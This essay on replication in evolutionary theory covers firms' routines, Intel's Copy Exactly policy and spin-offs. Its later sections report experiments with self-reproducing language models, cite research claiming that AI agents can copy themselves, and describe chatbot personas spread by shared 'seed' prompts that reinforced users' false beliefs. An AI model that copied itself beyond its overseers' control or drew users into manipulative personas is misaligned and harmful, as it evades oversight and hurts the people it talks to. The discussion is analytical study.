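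*Generative Replication and the Evolution of Complexity*, a later paper by Hodgson and Knudsen, counts routines among the clearest examples of replicators. It retells a story from the historian Elting Morison about a light gun used for coastal defence during the Second World War. Experts trying to speed up its firing noticed that the crew stopped and stood to attention each time the gun went off. Nobody knew why until an old colonel realised that this was how crews had once held the horses. The gun dated from the Boer War, when horses pulled it, and drill had passed on the response to each new set of recruits long after the horses had gone.

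The story is only an anecdote, and it depends on the colonel being right. But it fits the definition well, with the firing of the gun as the signal and the pause as the response. It is also an example of a routine that survived without being useful.

The result of the stronger test can depend on a debatable choice of interactor, though. Hodgson and Knudsen say that computer viruses are replicators but not generative ones, because they usually damage the programs they infect, which are "arguably" their interactors. Biological viruses pass because their interactor is their own protein coat, not the host. The test would also rule out a routine that slowly ruined every firm that adopted it, although such a routine might spread for a while, much as the *t* haplotype spreads among mice.

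Hodgson and Knudsen's argument about errors is more useful. A read error happens when a firm has the right instruction but misapplies it, while a copy error changes the instruction itself. Suppose an instruction has two possible versions, and staff misapply it 10 per cent of the time. If they always teach newcomers the correct version, the error rate is still 10 per cent after a hundred rounds of copying. Now suppose nobody misapplies the instruction, but 1 per cent of copies switch to the other version. About 10 per cent of copies are wrong after 11 rounds, and 43 per cent after a hundred. In their simulations, which mostly used strings of 100 such two-way settings, even low rates of copy error could prevent complexity from building up, although selection reduced the damage.

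In this calculation, each branch copies the one before it. If every new branch copied the original instead, 1 per cent would be wrong however many branches there were. A firm can therefore limit errors by always copying the original, as well as by copying more carefully.

### Copy Exactly

The chip maker Intel has probably gone further in copying its own factories than any other well-known firm. In the 1980s, whenever it moved a new technology from development into a production factory, the yield (the proportion of chips that worked) dropped and then recovered. Staff called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the graph. Intel (1998) says that managers had limited success against this problem until they adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, which required production factories to copy the development factory's process steps, machines, suppliers, plumbing, clean rooms and training methods.

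Intel copied its factories down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. In *Copy Exactly* (STVP, 2024), a recorded talk at Stanford University, an Intel executive says that the factories even have the same paint and tiles. When he proposed the policy, the 21 people at the meeting asked to vote on it, and he agreed but said that he had 22 votes.

Engineers from the development and production sites copied the factories and inspected both sites. They compared what went into each machine, such as gases and heat, then what came out of each step, then test structures on the silicon, and finally the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find out why. They were not supposed to compensate by adjusting something else, because that might upset a property that nobody was measuring.

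Intel's engineers disliked the policy because they were used to improving things. Gasser (1998), in the Intel paper *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, argues that "uncontrolled engineering innovation" had limited output when the company transferred earlier technologies. Each change might be sensible in itself, but the steps in making a chip affect each other. If a new factory introduces ten changes and its yield falls, any one of them, or any of the 45 pairs, might be responsible. In one earlier case, the length of a cooling hose had a disastrous effect. Under Copy Exactly, engineers had few differences to check when a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring of some chips, and they traced it to a typing error in a recipe in a week.

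Intel's policy banned local variation. Engineers could still propose improvements, but the company had to introduce them at all its sites together. Intel did not use the policy while developing a new process, when it wanted people to experiment.

Intel reported that two factories opened under the policy matched the development factory's yields from the start. In the previous generation of technology, matching them had taken about a year. This is good evidence that exact copying helped, but the results come from Intel's own staff, and other changes at the company between the two generations may have contributed.

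By Dawkins's test, the process is a very good replicator. If the development factory had a pointless extra bend in a pipe, the new factory would have it too. But exact copying removes variation, one of Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Factories that share a process can't do better or worse because of it, so the best process can't spread through the growth of the factories that use it. Improvements come from changes that engineers test and managers approve. An approved change reaches every factory, much as a mutation in a fertilised egg reaches every cell of the animal.

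### Chains and the Arrow core

Chains of shops and restaurants face the same choice about how closely to copy. Winter and the management scholar Gabriel Szulanski discussed it in *Replication as Strategy* (2001), which says that companies in more than 60 industries were growing by opening many similar outlets. They argued that such a company first explores, creating and refining its way of doing business, and only then stabilises it and copies it on a large scale, whereas people often think of the process as finding a simple formula and repeating it.

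B cells make a similar switch when they stop mutating, but a company running a chain has to judge when it has explored enough. If it settles on a design too early, it will copy the mistakes as well.

Winter and Szulanski called the knowledge that a company would ideally copy the "Arrow core", after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes it as the full and correct specification of the features that can and should be copied and the settings where they work best. In practice a company has only a template that approximates this.

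Copying more than necessary can therefore make sense. Suppose an outlet has 100 features, ten of which are essential, but nobody knows which ten. If the owner of a new outlet drops five features at random, the chance of losing at least one essential feature is 42 per cent. Most people would drop the paint colour before the recipe, so their risk is lower. But judgement helps least with features whose importance is hard to see, like the length of Intel's hose.

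Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, in *Reproducing Knowledge*, used long-run data on a franchise, a business whose outlets belong to separate owners. They tested whether precise copying works better than adapting to local conditions, as chains are commonly believed to need to do, and linked inaccurate copying to the failure of outlets. But an owner whose outlet is already failing has more reason to experiment, so the trouble may have come before the inaccurate copying.

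A chain must also choose which outlets to copy as templates. Lawrence (2025), in *Replication using templates*, studied how the units of a very large American retail chain learned a new practice. Managers had limited attention to divide between the template and their own experience. She concluded that when units or their settings are similar, it is better to choose a few high-performing templates than many.

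Gupta, Hoopes and Knott point out in *Redesigning routines for replication* that when the setting is completely new, neither exact copying nor gradual change is quite right, so the firm has to redesign the routine beforehand. In the case they studied, the redesign failed. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that managers can easily work out which parts of a routine matter.

### Companies founded by former employees

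In this literature, a spin-off is a firm founded by people who left an existing one, usually in the same industry. It looks more like an offspring than a new factory does, because it has its own owners and can outlive its parent. It also passes through a narrow bottleneck, since it inherits only what its few founders know and remember.

The American economist Steven Klepper did much of the work on spin-offs, companies founded by former employees of firms in the same industry. In *Entry by Spinoffs*, he and Sally Sleeper built a model in which spin-offs exploit knowledge from their parent firms. The model predicted which firms would have spin-offs, under what market conditions, and how the spin-offs would be related to their parents. Klepper and Sleeper tested it with data on every firm that entered the laser industry from its beginnings until 1994. The data supported the model's basic premise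 that spin-offs inherit knowledge that shapes them at birth.

Klepper's work on early American car makers is more informative about performance. The leading firms had more spin-offs than the others, and their spin-offs tended to do better. If successful firms have more spin-offs, and a firm's success predicts the success of its spin-offs, then Lewontin's conditions hold, even in his strict 1970 version.

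A positive association between the performance of parent firms and their spin-offs does not alone show whether the heritability of performance is nearer 0.2 or 1. Even an exact figure would not show what caused the resemblance. Good firms may attract able people who would have founded successful companies wherever they had worked before. Parent and spin-off are also often in the same town, with the same suppliers and customers. As with birth weight in Haig's example, selection might then have no cumulative effect despite the resemblance.

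To show that routines are responsible, researchers would have to find particular practices in the parent, check that they reappear in its spin-offs more often than in other new firms, and see whether the firms that have them do better. Klepper argued that employees often leave because they disagree with their employer about what the firm should do, so some differences between a spin-off and its parent would be deliberate. The spin-off evidence therefore supports heredity among firms better than it supports replication of routines.

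### What counts as the interactor

Hodgson and Knudsen base their case that firms are interactors on four tests, which they regard as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The tests use the probability that one thing perishes if another does.

1. If the firm perishes, its routines almost certainly perish with it.
2. The routines are part of the firm's structure and meet the outside world through it.
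3. No replicator or interactor outside this set is likely to perish because the firm does, or the other way round.
4. The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can be expected to have.

The first test excludes the employees' habits and genes, because these survive a bankruptcy. The third is meant to exclude teams within the firm, since a team usually breaks up when its firm fails. Mergers complicate this, because part of a firm may continue inside the buyer. Hodgson and Knudsen count a merged firm as surviving, and note that teams and routines rarely survive a merger intact.

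Taken literally, the third test excludes too much. A mouse's sperm die if the mouse does, but they are the interactors that explain the spread of the *t* haplotype. A fluke may also die with its snail. A franchise outlet could hardly carry on as before if the chain collapsed, yet outlets open and close according to how well they trade, and each closure removes a set of copied routines. By Hull's definition the outlet seems to be an interactor, and so does the chain when it competes with other chains. The third test would be more reasonable if it allowed interactors within interactors, which Hodgson and Knudsen accept for people within firms.

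### Changing routines on purpose

Genes mutate without regard to what would be useful, but managers change routines because they expect an improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that this difference affects only where variation comes from. Plant and animal breeders also choose with a purpose, and Darwin used their work as a model of natural selection. Managers also select when they keep one routine and drop another, using their own judgement of what works. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this "vicarious selection", because the judgement stands in for the test of the market.

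The reply is right, but it leaves out how well managers can predict which routines will work. The more often they predict correctly, the more their knowledge explains why firms suit their markets, and the less selection does. Gupta and colleagues' failed redesign and the engineers' attempted improvements that reduced Intel's yields both suggest that foresight can be poor when many parts interact. It may be much better for simple decisions, such as shop opening hours.

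A related worry is that routines are inherited in the way that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who wrote before Darwin, thought bodily traits were. People copy habits by watching behaviour, so if someone has adapted a habit for a particular day, an imitator may learn the adapted version, as though a stick insect that had lost a leg had five-legged daughters. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that this can happen and that too much of it would destroy whatever selection had achieved. They ask whether anything in societies protects replicators from such changes, as the separation of eggs from the rest of the body protects genes, and suggest that pressure to conform may do so. Copy Exactly did protect Intel's routines, but Intel needed a change-control board, regular inspections and a determined executive to enforce it.

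### Firms that change without dying

A firm can adopt a rival's routine and stay in business, whereas a stick insect cannot exchange her genome for a better one. Such imitation accounted for most of the change in the table above. Defenders of economic replicators can say that imitation is a kind of replication, since it increases the number of copies of a routine even if no firm goes bankrupt. Hodgson and Knudsen count it as replication, provided that firms copy the routines of the more profitable firms. The profitable firm's success then helps to cause the copying, so the firm is still the interactor.

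That condition matters because firms might instead copy whatever consultants are recommending that year. The routine would still replicate, but its spread would have nothing to do with the success of the firms that use it. The relevant interactor might then be the consultancy, whose routine spreads because it sells well. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know who copied whom and why, as well as how common the routine became.

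Some sociologists doubt that firms change their routines as easily as the objection supposes. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection among organisations acts on deeply embedded and durable rules. If they are right, the table's column without imitation is more accurate for the most basic routines, and the column with imitation is more accurate for superficial ones. Williams's definition of the evolutionary gene suggests that a routine is a good unit for selection if the firms that have it grow or shrink, relative to their rivals, faster than they change it. The weaker routine in the example would fail this test, because it loses about 8 per cent a year relative to its rival through slower growth, while firms abandon it at 20 per cent a year. The better routine would pass, because no firm abandons it.

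### Growth without reproduction

Unlike successful animals, which have offspring, successful firms in Nelson and Winter's model grow. This is a serious objection to calling the firm a replicator, but Hodgson and Knudsen claim only that it is an interactor, which need not reproduce. They leave open whether a firm can also be a replicator.

A firm's growth counts as replication only if it produces more copies of the firm's routines, and often it doesn't. A chain that opens ten outlets has ten more copies of its way of running an outlet. But a software company that sells ten times as many licences may still have only one sales team and one way of writing code, so its market share can grow while the number of copies of its routines stays the same. Nelson and Winter's measure, the share of an industry's capital or output that a routine governs, works well for economists, but it would be misleading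 to treat it as a count of replicators.

The copies inside a firm also resemble the genes in a body in that they can all be lost together. If a chain fails, its routines survive only where other firms have imitated them or former employees have taken them elsewhere. Those outside copies are the counterpart of the genes in eggs and sperm. A chain has no fixed lifespan, so its internal copies need not be dead ends in Dawkins's sense, but having many of them offers little protection if they all depend on one company.

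### Selecting firms without selecting routines

A firm may prosper because of a patent, a good location or luck, and all its routines will then spread as it grows. The same paint and tiles are in every new Intel factory because Intel could afford to build factories, and presumably not because they improve chips. Hodgson and Knudsen deal with this by using Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. When the market selects firms, it may select for some of their routines, while others spread only because they belong to the same firms. Genes can spread in a similar way when they lie close to a favoured gene on a chromosome.

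In genetics, recombination eventually separates a useful gene from its neighbours. Something similar happens to routines when firms imitate only some of a rival's practices, or when founders take only part of what they learned to a new company. When firms copy everything, the whole package succeeds or fails together, and nobody can tell from the profits which part earned them. Exact copying is therefore a good way to preserve a successful firm's methods, but it reveals little about why they work. To find out, someone has to vary one feature at a time, as Intel did in its development factory, or compare outlets that differ in only a few respects.

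## Language models built to reproduce in the laboratory

Intel needed inspectors and a change-control board to keep its factories alike, but any computer can copy a file perfectly. The weights of a language model, an AI model that produces text, are such a file, so by Dawkins's criteria a language model should be an excellent replicator. But a line of such models might not be able to evolve, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on.

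Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested several ways a model might reproduce to see which allow evolution. The paper is a single-author manuscript submitted to *Artificial Life*, so its results are preliminary. An AI model wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze says he reviewed its work.

### Using one description twice

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines generally make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things make offspring at least as complicated as they are. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, describe two ways he found for a machine to reproduce without loss of complexity. It could examine itself part by part and build a copy as it went, or carry a description of itself and build from that.

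The second solution starts from two simpler machines, as Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, explains:

- The constructor reads a description and builds whatever machine it specifies.
- The copier duplicates any description without acting on it.

Neither a constructor nor a copier can reproduce alone. A constructor that has a description of itself can build a second constructor, but the new one has no description and so builds nothing. A copier only makes more descriptions. Von Neumann therefore combined them in a machine that builds from a description, then copies the description and attaches the copy to what it has built. If the description is of the combined machine itself, the machine builds a second one that can do the same.

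Cells use DNA in both ways. Enzymes copy it regardless of what it encodes, and other machinery follows its instructions to make proteins. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The scheme also explains which changes offspring inherit. Offspring do not inherit a broken part of the machine, because they are built from the description. A change to the description goes into both the new machine and the copy attached to it, so later generations have it too. Dawkins made the same distinction between a stick insect's lost leg and a mutation in her egg. Doubrovinski turns it into a test for self-reproduction in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The heritable part of an object is its code and the rest is its machine. The object counts as a self-reproducer only if removing the machine stops the code from being copied.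 The test excludes patterns that multiply only because the grid's rules copy every pattern.

Von Neumann added that a self-reproducer must be able to pass on mutations, which a growing crystal cannot do in any interesting way. Sayama and Nehaniv therefore use "self-replication" for making identical copies and "self-reproduction" for copying that allows inherited variation.

### Five ways for a model to reproduce

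A language model cannot normally read its own weights, but a program can copy them, and the model can write text used to train another model. Hintze compares five possibilities.

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | What plays the phenotype | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | The model's behaviour | A file copy |
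| Writing a text genome that trains a new model | The text | Random errors as the model writes the text | The trained weights and what they do | Training a small model |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights, with changes | Random changes to the weights | The text that the weights produce | A file copy |
| Teaching a child from samples | A text genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Random errors in what the parent writes | The child's weights and abilities | Days on a powerful chip |
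| Copying the weights and training the copy further | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | The behaviour of the retrained model | One round of further training |

Hintze did not test the last of these. He identifies the phenotype only for the text genome and the mutated weights, so the other entries in that column extend his reasoning. He also did not need to test plain file copying, because safety researchers already study whether AI agents can copy themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that some could.

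A text genome works much like von Neumann's description. It is both a program that trains a new network and the text that the network learns to recite. The network later writes the text out, choosing each character partly at random, and any mistakes are mutations. The environment, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the program in each genome, prompts the resulting network to write, and treats the output as the next generation. These networks had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has.

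In an earlier experiment, *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021), small networks learned to reproduce the code that trained them. The first version made exact copies, so Schmidgall added random changes to a few settings and let only 16 programs run at a time. Over 500 programs, the average training time fell from 175 seconds to 41. A separate instruction made these mutations, whereas most mutations in Hintze's experiment are the network's own copying mistakes.

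### Selection on text genomes

Hintze first followed one lineage for three generations and had the model write 20 offspring genomes in each generation. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. None of the other offspring could reproduce, because nearly all of the text was working code and almost any mistake broke it.

To test whether offspring inherit mutations, he needed a harmless mutation, so he added text that the program ignored. One offspring misspelled a word in this text but could still reproduce. All 20 of its offspring had the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The text is therefore a replicator by Dawkins's test, because a difference in one copy caused the same difference in later copies.

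He next looked for selection in a population of 100. Its ancestor was a deliberately poor copier, with only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring exact copies. Its settings were spread over many short lines of text, so that a mistake could change the network slightly without breaking it. Each organism received 40 units of computing, used some for its own training, and used the rest to make offspring at one unit each. The ancestor's training took 15.6 units, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, without excluding sterile ones.

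After 16 generations, 92 per cent of the average viable organism's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the increase. The ancestor made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts, a descendant with the first mutation made 12 in 21, and one with both made 21 in 25. All 88 organisms that could still reproduce at the end had inherited both mutations. The box did not inspect or score the genomes, so this is a clear case of selection on differences that arose in copying.

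But this is only one population, and it nearly died out. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. A computer fault had also destroyed the offspring of 39 organisms at the start. Repeated runs would show how often such a population recovers.

In an earlier run, the box chose parents in proportion to how fast they reproduced, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant had destroyed its own settings and hardly trained its network, so it reproduced extremely fast. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

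The mutant had fecundity without copying fidelity, but it could win only because the rule put no limit on the reward for speed. With a fixed budget, even an organism that spent nothing on training could make only 40 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24, so it could not have crowded out all the others in one generation. Hintze concludes that fitness must depend on descendants that can themselves reproduce.

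### What selection keeps and what it loses

Hintze also tested whether a text genome could adapt to a task other than copying, a simple game in which a controller has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A line of 64 letters in the genome specified the controller. The training program was set up so that the network often varied these letters but copied the rest of the genome fairly accurately.

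Hintze followed a single lineage. At each step the organism wrote 20 offspring, and the box replaced it with the best player among those that could reproduce. This was artificial selection, because the box selected offspring by their scores. The first organism got 47.5 per cent of the trials right, no better than chance, and the lineage had a perfect controller by step 107. It improved about as fast as simulated lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the letters, so the language model was a workable source of variation but not an especially good one.

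Restricting the mistakes to part of the genome seems to have been essential. B cells do something similar with their antibody genes. Hintze compares his replicator to disease-causing bacteria in which a few stretches of DNA mutate unusually often.

He used two other lineages to see what happens to text that is not under selection. One genome included a short story that the program copied but never used. After 300 steps the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Selection in this lineage favoured cheap and accurate copying, and the cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The other genome included 100 questions with their answers, which its model could recite on request. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of them and the model could answer only 84. So a lineage evolved for one purpose could lose other abilities because nothing selected for them.

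### When weights are the genome

In the next experiments, each organism passed on its weights. The weights produced a program that copied them with small random changes and also contained a controller for the block game. The child inherited the altered weights and produced its own program text, so it did not inherit mistakes in the parent's text.

Hintze ran 400 populations of 100 organisms for up to 5,000 generations, with 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, each of the 10,761 weights had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, or about one changed weight per copy. Most populations at this rate died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. At the lower rates, organisms took longer to lose the ability to reproduce. Those that could still reproduce handled on average only 57 to 60 per cent of the trials correctly, compared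 with 50 per cent for the ancestor. No population came close to evolving a perfect controller.

Twelve of the populations with the highest mutation rate survived in an unexpected way. Mutations had made nearly all of their viable organisms write a text in which the instruction for changing the weights no longer worked. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. The same kind of change had spread independently in each of the 12 populations.

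If mutations make a tenth of an organism's children unable to reproduce, a rival that doesn't mutate leaves ten viable children for every nine, so its numbers grow about 11 per cent faster each generation. If the rival starts as one organism in 100 and chance plays no part, its descendants make up half the population after about 44 generations. A mutation that improved the controller by one trial would give a larger advantage, 20 per cent under Hintze's scoring, but such mutations were evidently rare, whereas broken children were lost in every generation.

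Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, describe how selection tends to lower the mutation rate even where a higher one would lead to better adaptation in the long run. This happens because harmful mutations reduce a population's fitness continuously, while the benefits of useful ones come later. In living things the rate cannot fall to zero, partly because more accurate copying takes more time and energy. A computer can copy a file exactly with very little computation, so a line of copied models can stop mutating altogether.

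Hintze also tried giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that test died out, either because too many children were broken or because too few were different. He leaves open whether someone could design a better replicator of this kind. The success of the text genome suggests one way to try: confining mutations to the weights that affect the task, though it may be hard to find weights that affect nothing else.

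### Why a perfect copier stops evolving

A population of perfect copiers can still change if it starts with different variants. If Lewontin's two strains of bacteria never mutated, the faster strain would still take over, but selection would then have no variation left to act on. Hintze writes that a model which copies its weight file cannot evolve. This holds in the sense that a line descended from one model has no variants for selection to act on from the start.

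This qualifies Dawkins's list of the marks of a good replicator. Eigen's error threshold shows why copying must not be too inaccurate, and Hintze's frozen populations show what happens when it is too accurate. Accuracy always helps to preserve a particular sequence, but the long series of small improvements that interested Williams and Dawkins also needs occasional errors or some other source of new variants. For example, when a company copies its model's weights exactly, its engineers can supply the new variants.

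### Weights as body and as genome

Weights seem to change roles between these experiments. When the genome is text, each new network starts from fresh random numbers and gets its weights from training, as an animal's body comes from development. When the weights are mutated, the text develops instead, and it is lost when the organism dies. So whether an AI model's weights are its genes or its body depends on what the next generation is made from.

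The division between replicator and vehicle is not entirely clean for the text genome. In von Neumann's scheme the copier works directly on the description, but in Hintze's experiment the parent's network has to write the text out from what it has learned. If a researcher changed one weight in a parent, the effect would disappear with the parent unless it made the network write a letter differently, in which case the offspring would inherit the new letter.

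Hintze's models are therefore fairly similar to Godfrey-Smith's imaginary organism, with text in place of its DNA and a network in place of its proteins, and one could likewise treat the text and network as a single replicator. Calling the text the genome is still useful, because most changes to a network's weights would presumably not change the text.

The interactor in both kinds of experiment is the whole working organism, meaning a network together with the program that it writes or came from. Whether the organism succeeds or fails determines which text or weights the next generation receives.

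### Teaching a larger model's child

These tiny networks had learned almost nothing except their own genomes. For a more realistic test, Hintze took Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a published language model with 0.6 billion weights, and trained it further to recite a genome. The genome's program sampled text from the parent and trained a new network, starting from random weights, to make the same predictions as the parent.

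The child learned to copy the genome first. After about a billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one), most of the genomes it wrote worked. Its general knowledge was much poorer. After two billion tokens, its margin over chance was about a third of its parent's, averaged over seven standard tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. For example, if guessing scored 25 per cent on a test and the parent scored 70, a child with a third of the parent's margin would score 40.

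Two billion tokens is tiny compared with the roughly 36 trillion used to train the parent. More training would help, but it is not clear how much. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's margin, although a straight line fits the results as well. The child did worst on text unlike what the parent usually produces, and it lost more of the facts on which the parent had lower confidence. A grandchild would presumably lose more, but Hintze measured only the first generation.

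In Lewontin's terms this is inheritance, since a child taught by a model that knows more will probably know more. The child's genome is copied as text, with few mistakes, but the child learns its knowledge from examples, as a young bird learns its song, which is much less accurate. If selection favoured knowledgeable models, it would have to act through this learning.

Time and money are a more immediate obstacle. Sampling two billion tokens and training a child on them took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, for $100 to $200, or about three days on a powerful consumer graphics card. With ten billion tokens it would take 10 to 16 days. A generation of 100 such children would take one consumer card about four and a half years. Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write the genome itself. Among the models that Hintze asked to write one, the smallest to succeed had 27 billion weights,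 45 times as many.

### Copying and then retraining

The untested method would avoid most of these drawbacks. A model would copy its weights, which preserves all its knowledge, and then train the copy further on a body of text that it also passes on to the copy. Variation would come from changes to that text.

Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and does not count it as Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what the parent acquired. That seems too strict. If models in a population were retrained on different texts, the differences passed to their copies, and some models left more copies than others, all of Lewontin's conditions would hold. As with firms that copy each other's adapted habits, the difficulty would be keeping the gains. If each generation's retraining overwrote much of what the last one had learned, selection would have little time to act on it.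 An experiment could test whether retraining overwrites that much.

### The box and the virus

None of Hintze's models could reproduce without the box, which runs the programs, prompts the networks and supplies the computing. He replies that no living thing builds itself from scratch. People need a mate and certain nutrients, and a virus needs a cell to supply materials and machinery. He argues that his replicators meet one well-known definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", if we drop the requirement that the system be chemical.

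The comparison with viruses is a good defence of the claim that the models evolve, because viruses undoubtedly evolve and Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproducers was meant for things that depend on others to reproduce. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the models are alive, because biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. *What is life?* describes viruses as straddling the boundary between the living and the non-living, and *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* cites a 2009 article whose first reason for leaving them off the tree was that they are not alive.

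The methods also differ in how much of the copying the environment does. An operating system copies a weight file as it would any other file, much as some of Doubrovinski's grids copy every pattern, so the weights contribute nothing to the copying unless the model itself arranges it. In Hintze's box, by contrast, a text genome reaches the next generation only if the parent's network has learned to write it. These models therefore do more of their own reproducing than a copied file does, although Doubrovinski's proposed definition is for cellular automata and may not apply exactly.

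One large difference from a virus is that Hintze built his box to run whatever his models wrote, whereas cells did not evolve to help viruses and many have defences against them. A replicator outside the laboratory would have to find computers that would run its program and keep supplying power. That might not be hard for a tiny network, and Hintze thinks such replicators deserve attention because they need so little computing. He expects that a large model that reproduced by teaching would need so much computing that its spread would be easy to notice.

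## Personas and agent files that spread as text

Hintze's text genomes could reproduce only inside a box that ran whatever they wrote. Most text spreads because people repeat it, and Dawkins used this fact to argue that genes are not the only replicators. In *The Selfish Gene* he proposed another, the meme, which passes from person to person by imitation. *The role of categorization as a way of fidelity preservation* quotes his examples, which include tunes, ideas, catchphrases and clothes fashions. In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore describes memes as part of his larger claim that evolution must follow whenever information is copied with variation and selection.

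### Copying an idea or rebuilding it

The main objection to memes is that people rarely copy an idea the way a cell copies DNA. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that a listener nearly always reconstructs the idea and changes it. Someone who retells a fairy tale, for example, builds a new version from a memory of the plot and a general knowledge of how such tales go. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) discusses how much of transmission preserves information and how much reconstructs it.

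Scott Atran, another anthropologist, argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that accurate transmission of culture is the exception. Ideas change constantly as people communicate them, but the human mind limits how they vary. Information that suits the mind is easy for children to acquire and likely to recur in different cultures. If so, two versions of a story may be alike because human minds are alike, not because one is a copy of the other. This is a more serious problem for memes than a high error rate, because even a close resemblance may not be evidence of copying.

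The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts much of this but thinks replication is still a useful idea. In *Replicate After Reading* (2018), he distinguishes between information that a reader extracts from a text and information that the reader already has, which the text evokes.

If you hum the opening of "Happy Birthday", a listener can sing the rest from memory and probably won't repeat a wrong note. If you hum a tune you made up this morning, the listener has to get every note from you and will probably copy any wrong ones, so by Dawkins's test only the new tune replicates.

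Boudry adds that the answer depends on the level of detail we consider. Even the opening of "Happy Birthday" conveys your choice of song to the listener, though not the full tune. Picking one song out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no choices, while writing out the tune would take far more.

### A character that later models can play

A language model can play many characters, or personas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine had a chatbot, internally named Sydney, that became famous for its apparent sincerity and its odd relationship with people. According to *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026), this persona arose more or less by accident, from strange instructions and probably some technical faults. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but Sydney's words had already spread through blogs, social networks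 and newspapers, and from there they entered the training data of later models.

Milička and Bednářová had 12 models write 4,536 animal fables. The models received Bing's original instructions for a third of the fables and only the sentence "You are Sydney" for another third. Some newer models still repeated nearly identical phrases, as Sydney did, when given only the short prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the requests that came with the original instructions, but it seems to have played Sydney freely when it got only the name.

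The models had learned Sydney's style from their training data, and the three-word prompt only evoked it. Milička and Bednářová warn that this Sydney may not closely match the original, because the training data also contained a lot of writing about her. They published the fables for others to analyse but did not measure the resemblance, so it is hard to say how accurate this kind of inheritance is.

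### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez's online essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) describes a case in which users did much more to spread the personas. People came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened", and many then posted text that called up similar personas for others. Lopez named these spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals, as well as recursion and their own self-awareness.

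Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. This method finds only people who post in public, so it probably exaggerates how eager the typical user was to spread a persona. She also had few complete transcripts and had not interviewed the users.

| Month in 2025 | What Lopez typically found |
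|---|---|
| April | Users reported an awakening, nearly always with GPT-4o, a model that the company OpenAI offered in ChatGPT |
| May | Users introduced the persona on Reddit, with long statements that it had written |
| June | The user and the persona worked on a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights |
| July | Some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text, including exchanges between personas |
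| August | Activity fell, and some users went back to their old interests |

Lopez says the timing varied a lot and that she put some stages in this order to make the story easier to follow. The effects on users also varied, from preventing a suicide to causing one. She calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user, and she thought most personas did, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

Users shared prompts called seeds, which call up a spiral persona, and files called spores, which describe one particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, OpenAI's newer model, and about half produced a persona with "the right sort of vibe". She judged the results herself and reported no comparison with other mystical-sounding prompts. One of her readers made a rough comparison using mock New Age prose from a joke text generator. Two models replied in the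 same mystical style, while scrambled extracts from two occult books had no such effect, so a prompt may only need the right style to work.

### Do seeds carry a persona or trigger one?

Another reader compared seeds to prions. A prion can make a protein misfold only if the protein is already able to, so very little information passes between them. Similarly, models may already be able to produce a spiral persona, and the seed may just trigger it.

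Several facts support this. Lopez found users who were upset to see "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests the insights had arisen separately. Nearly all the cases began on GPT-4o, although other models could continue a persona once it existed. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but cases were rare until a burst at the start of April 2025, just after OpenAI updated the model. A text passed from user to user would normally spread more gradually.

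Spores are better candidates for replicators than seeds, because a spore gives a persona's particular name, history and manner, which a new model could not guess. A seed is closer to the opening of "Happy Birthday", which prompts people to sing a tune they already know. To test a seed, researchers could change an arbitrary detail in it and check whether the changed detail reappears in what the new persona writes, including any seeds of its own.

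### Text, persona, model and user

Biologists usually agree about what the replicator is in a mouse or a moth. For spiral personas, at least three answers are reasonable.

| Replicator | Interactor | What this explains best |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text of a seed or spore | The conversation it starts, including the user who posts the text again | Why some texts circulate more than others |
| A looser pattern of ideas, in any wording | The same conversation | Why personas from different texts are so alike |
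| The weights of GPT-4o | The chatbot that people use | Why nearly all cases began on one model |

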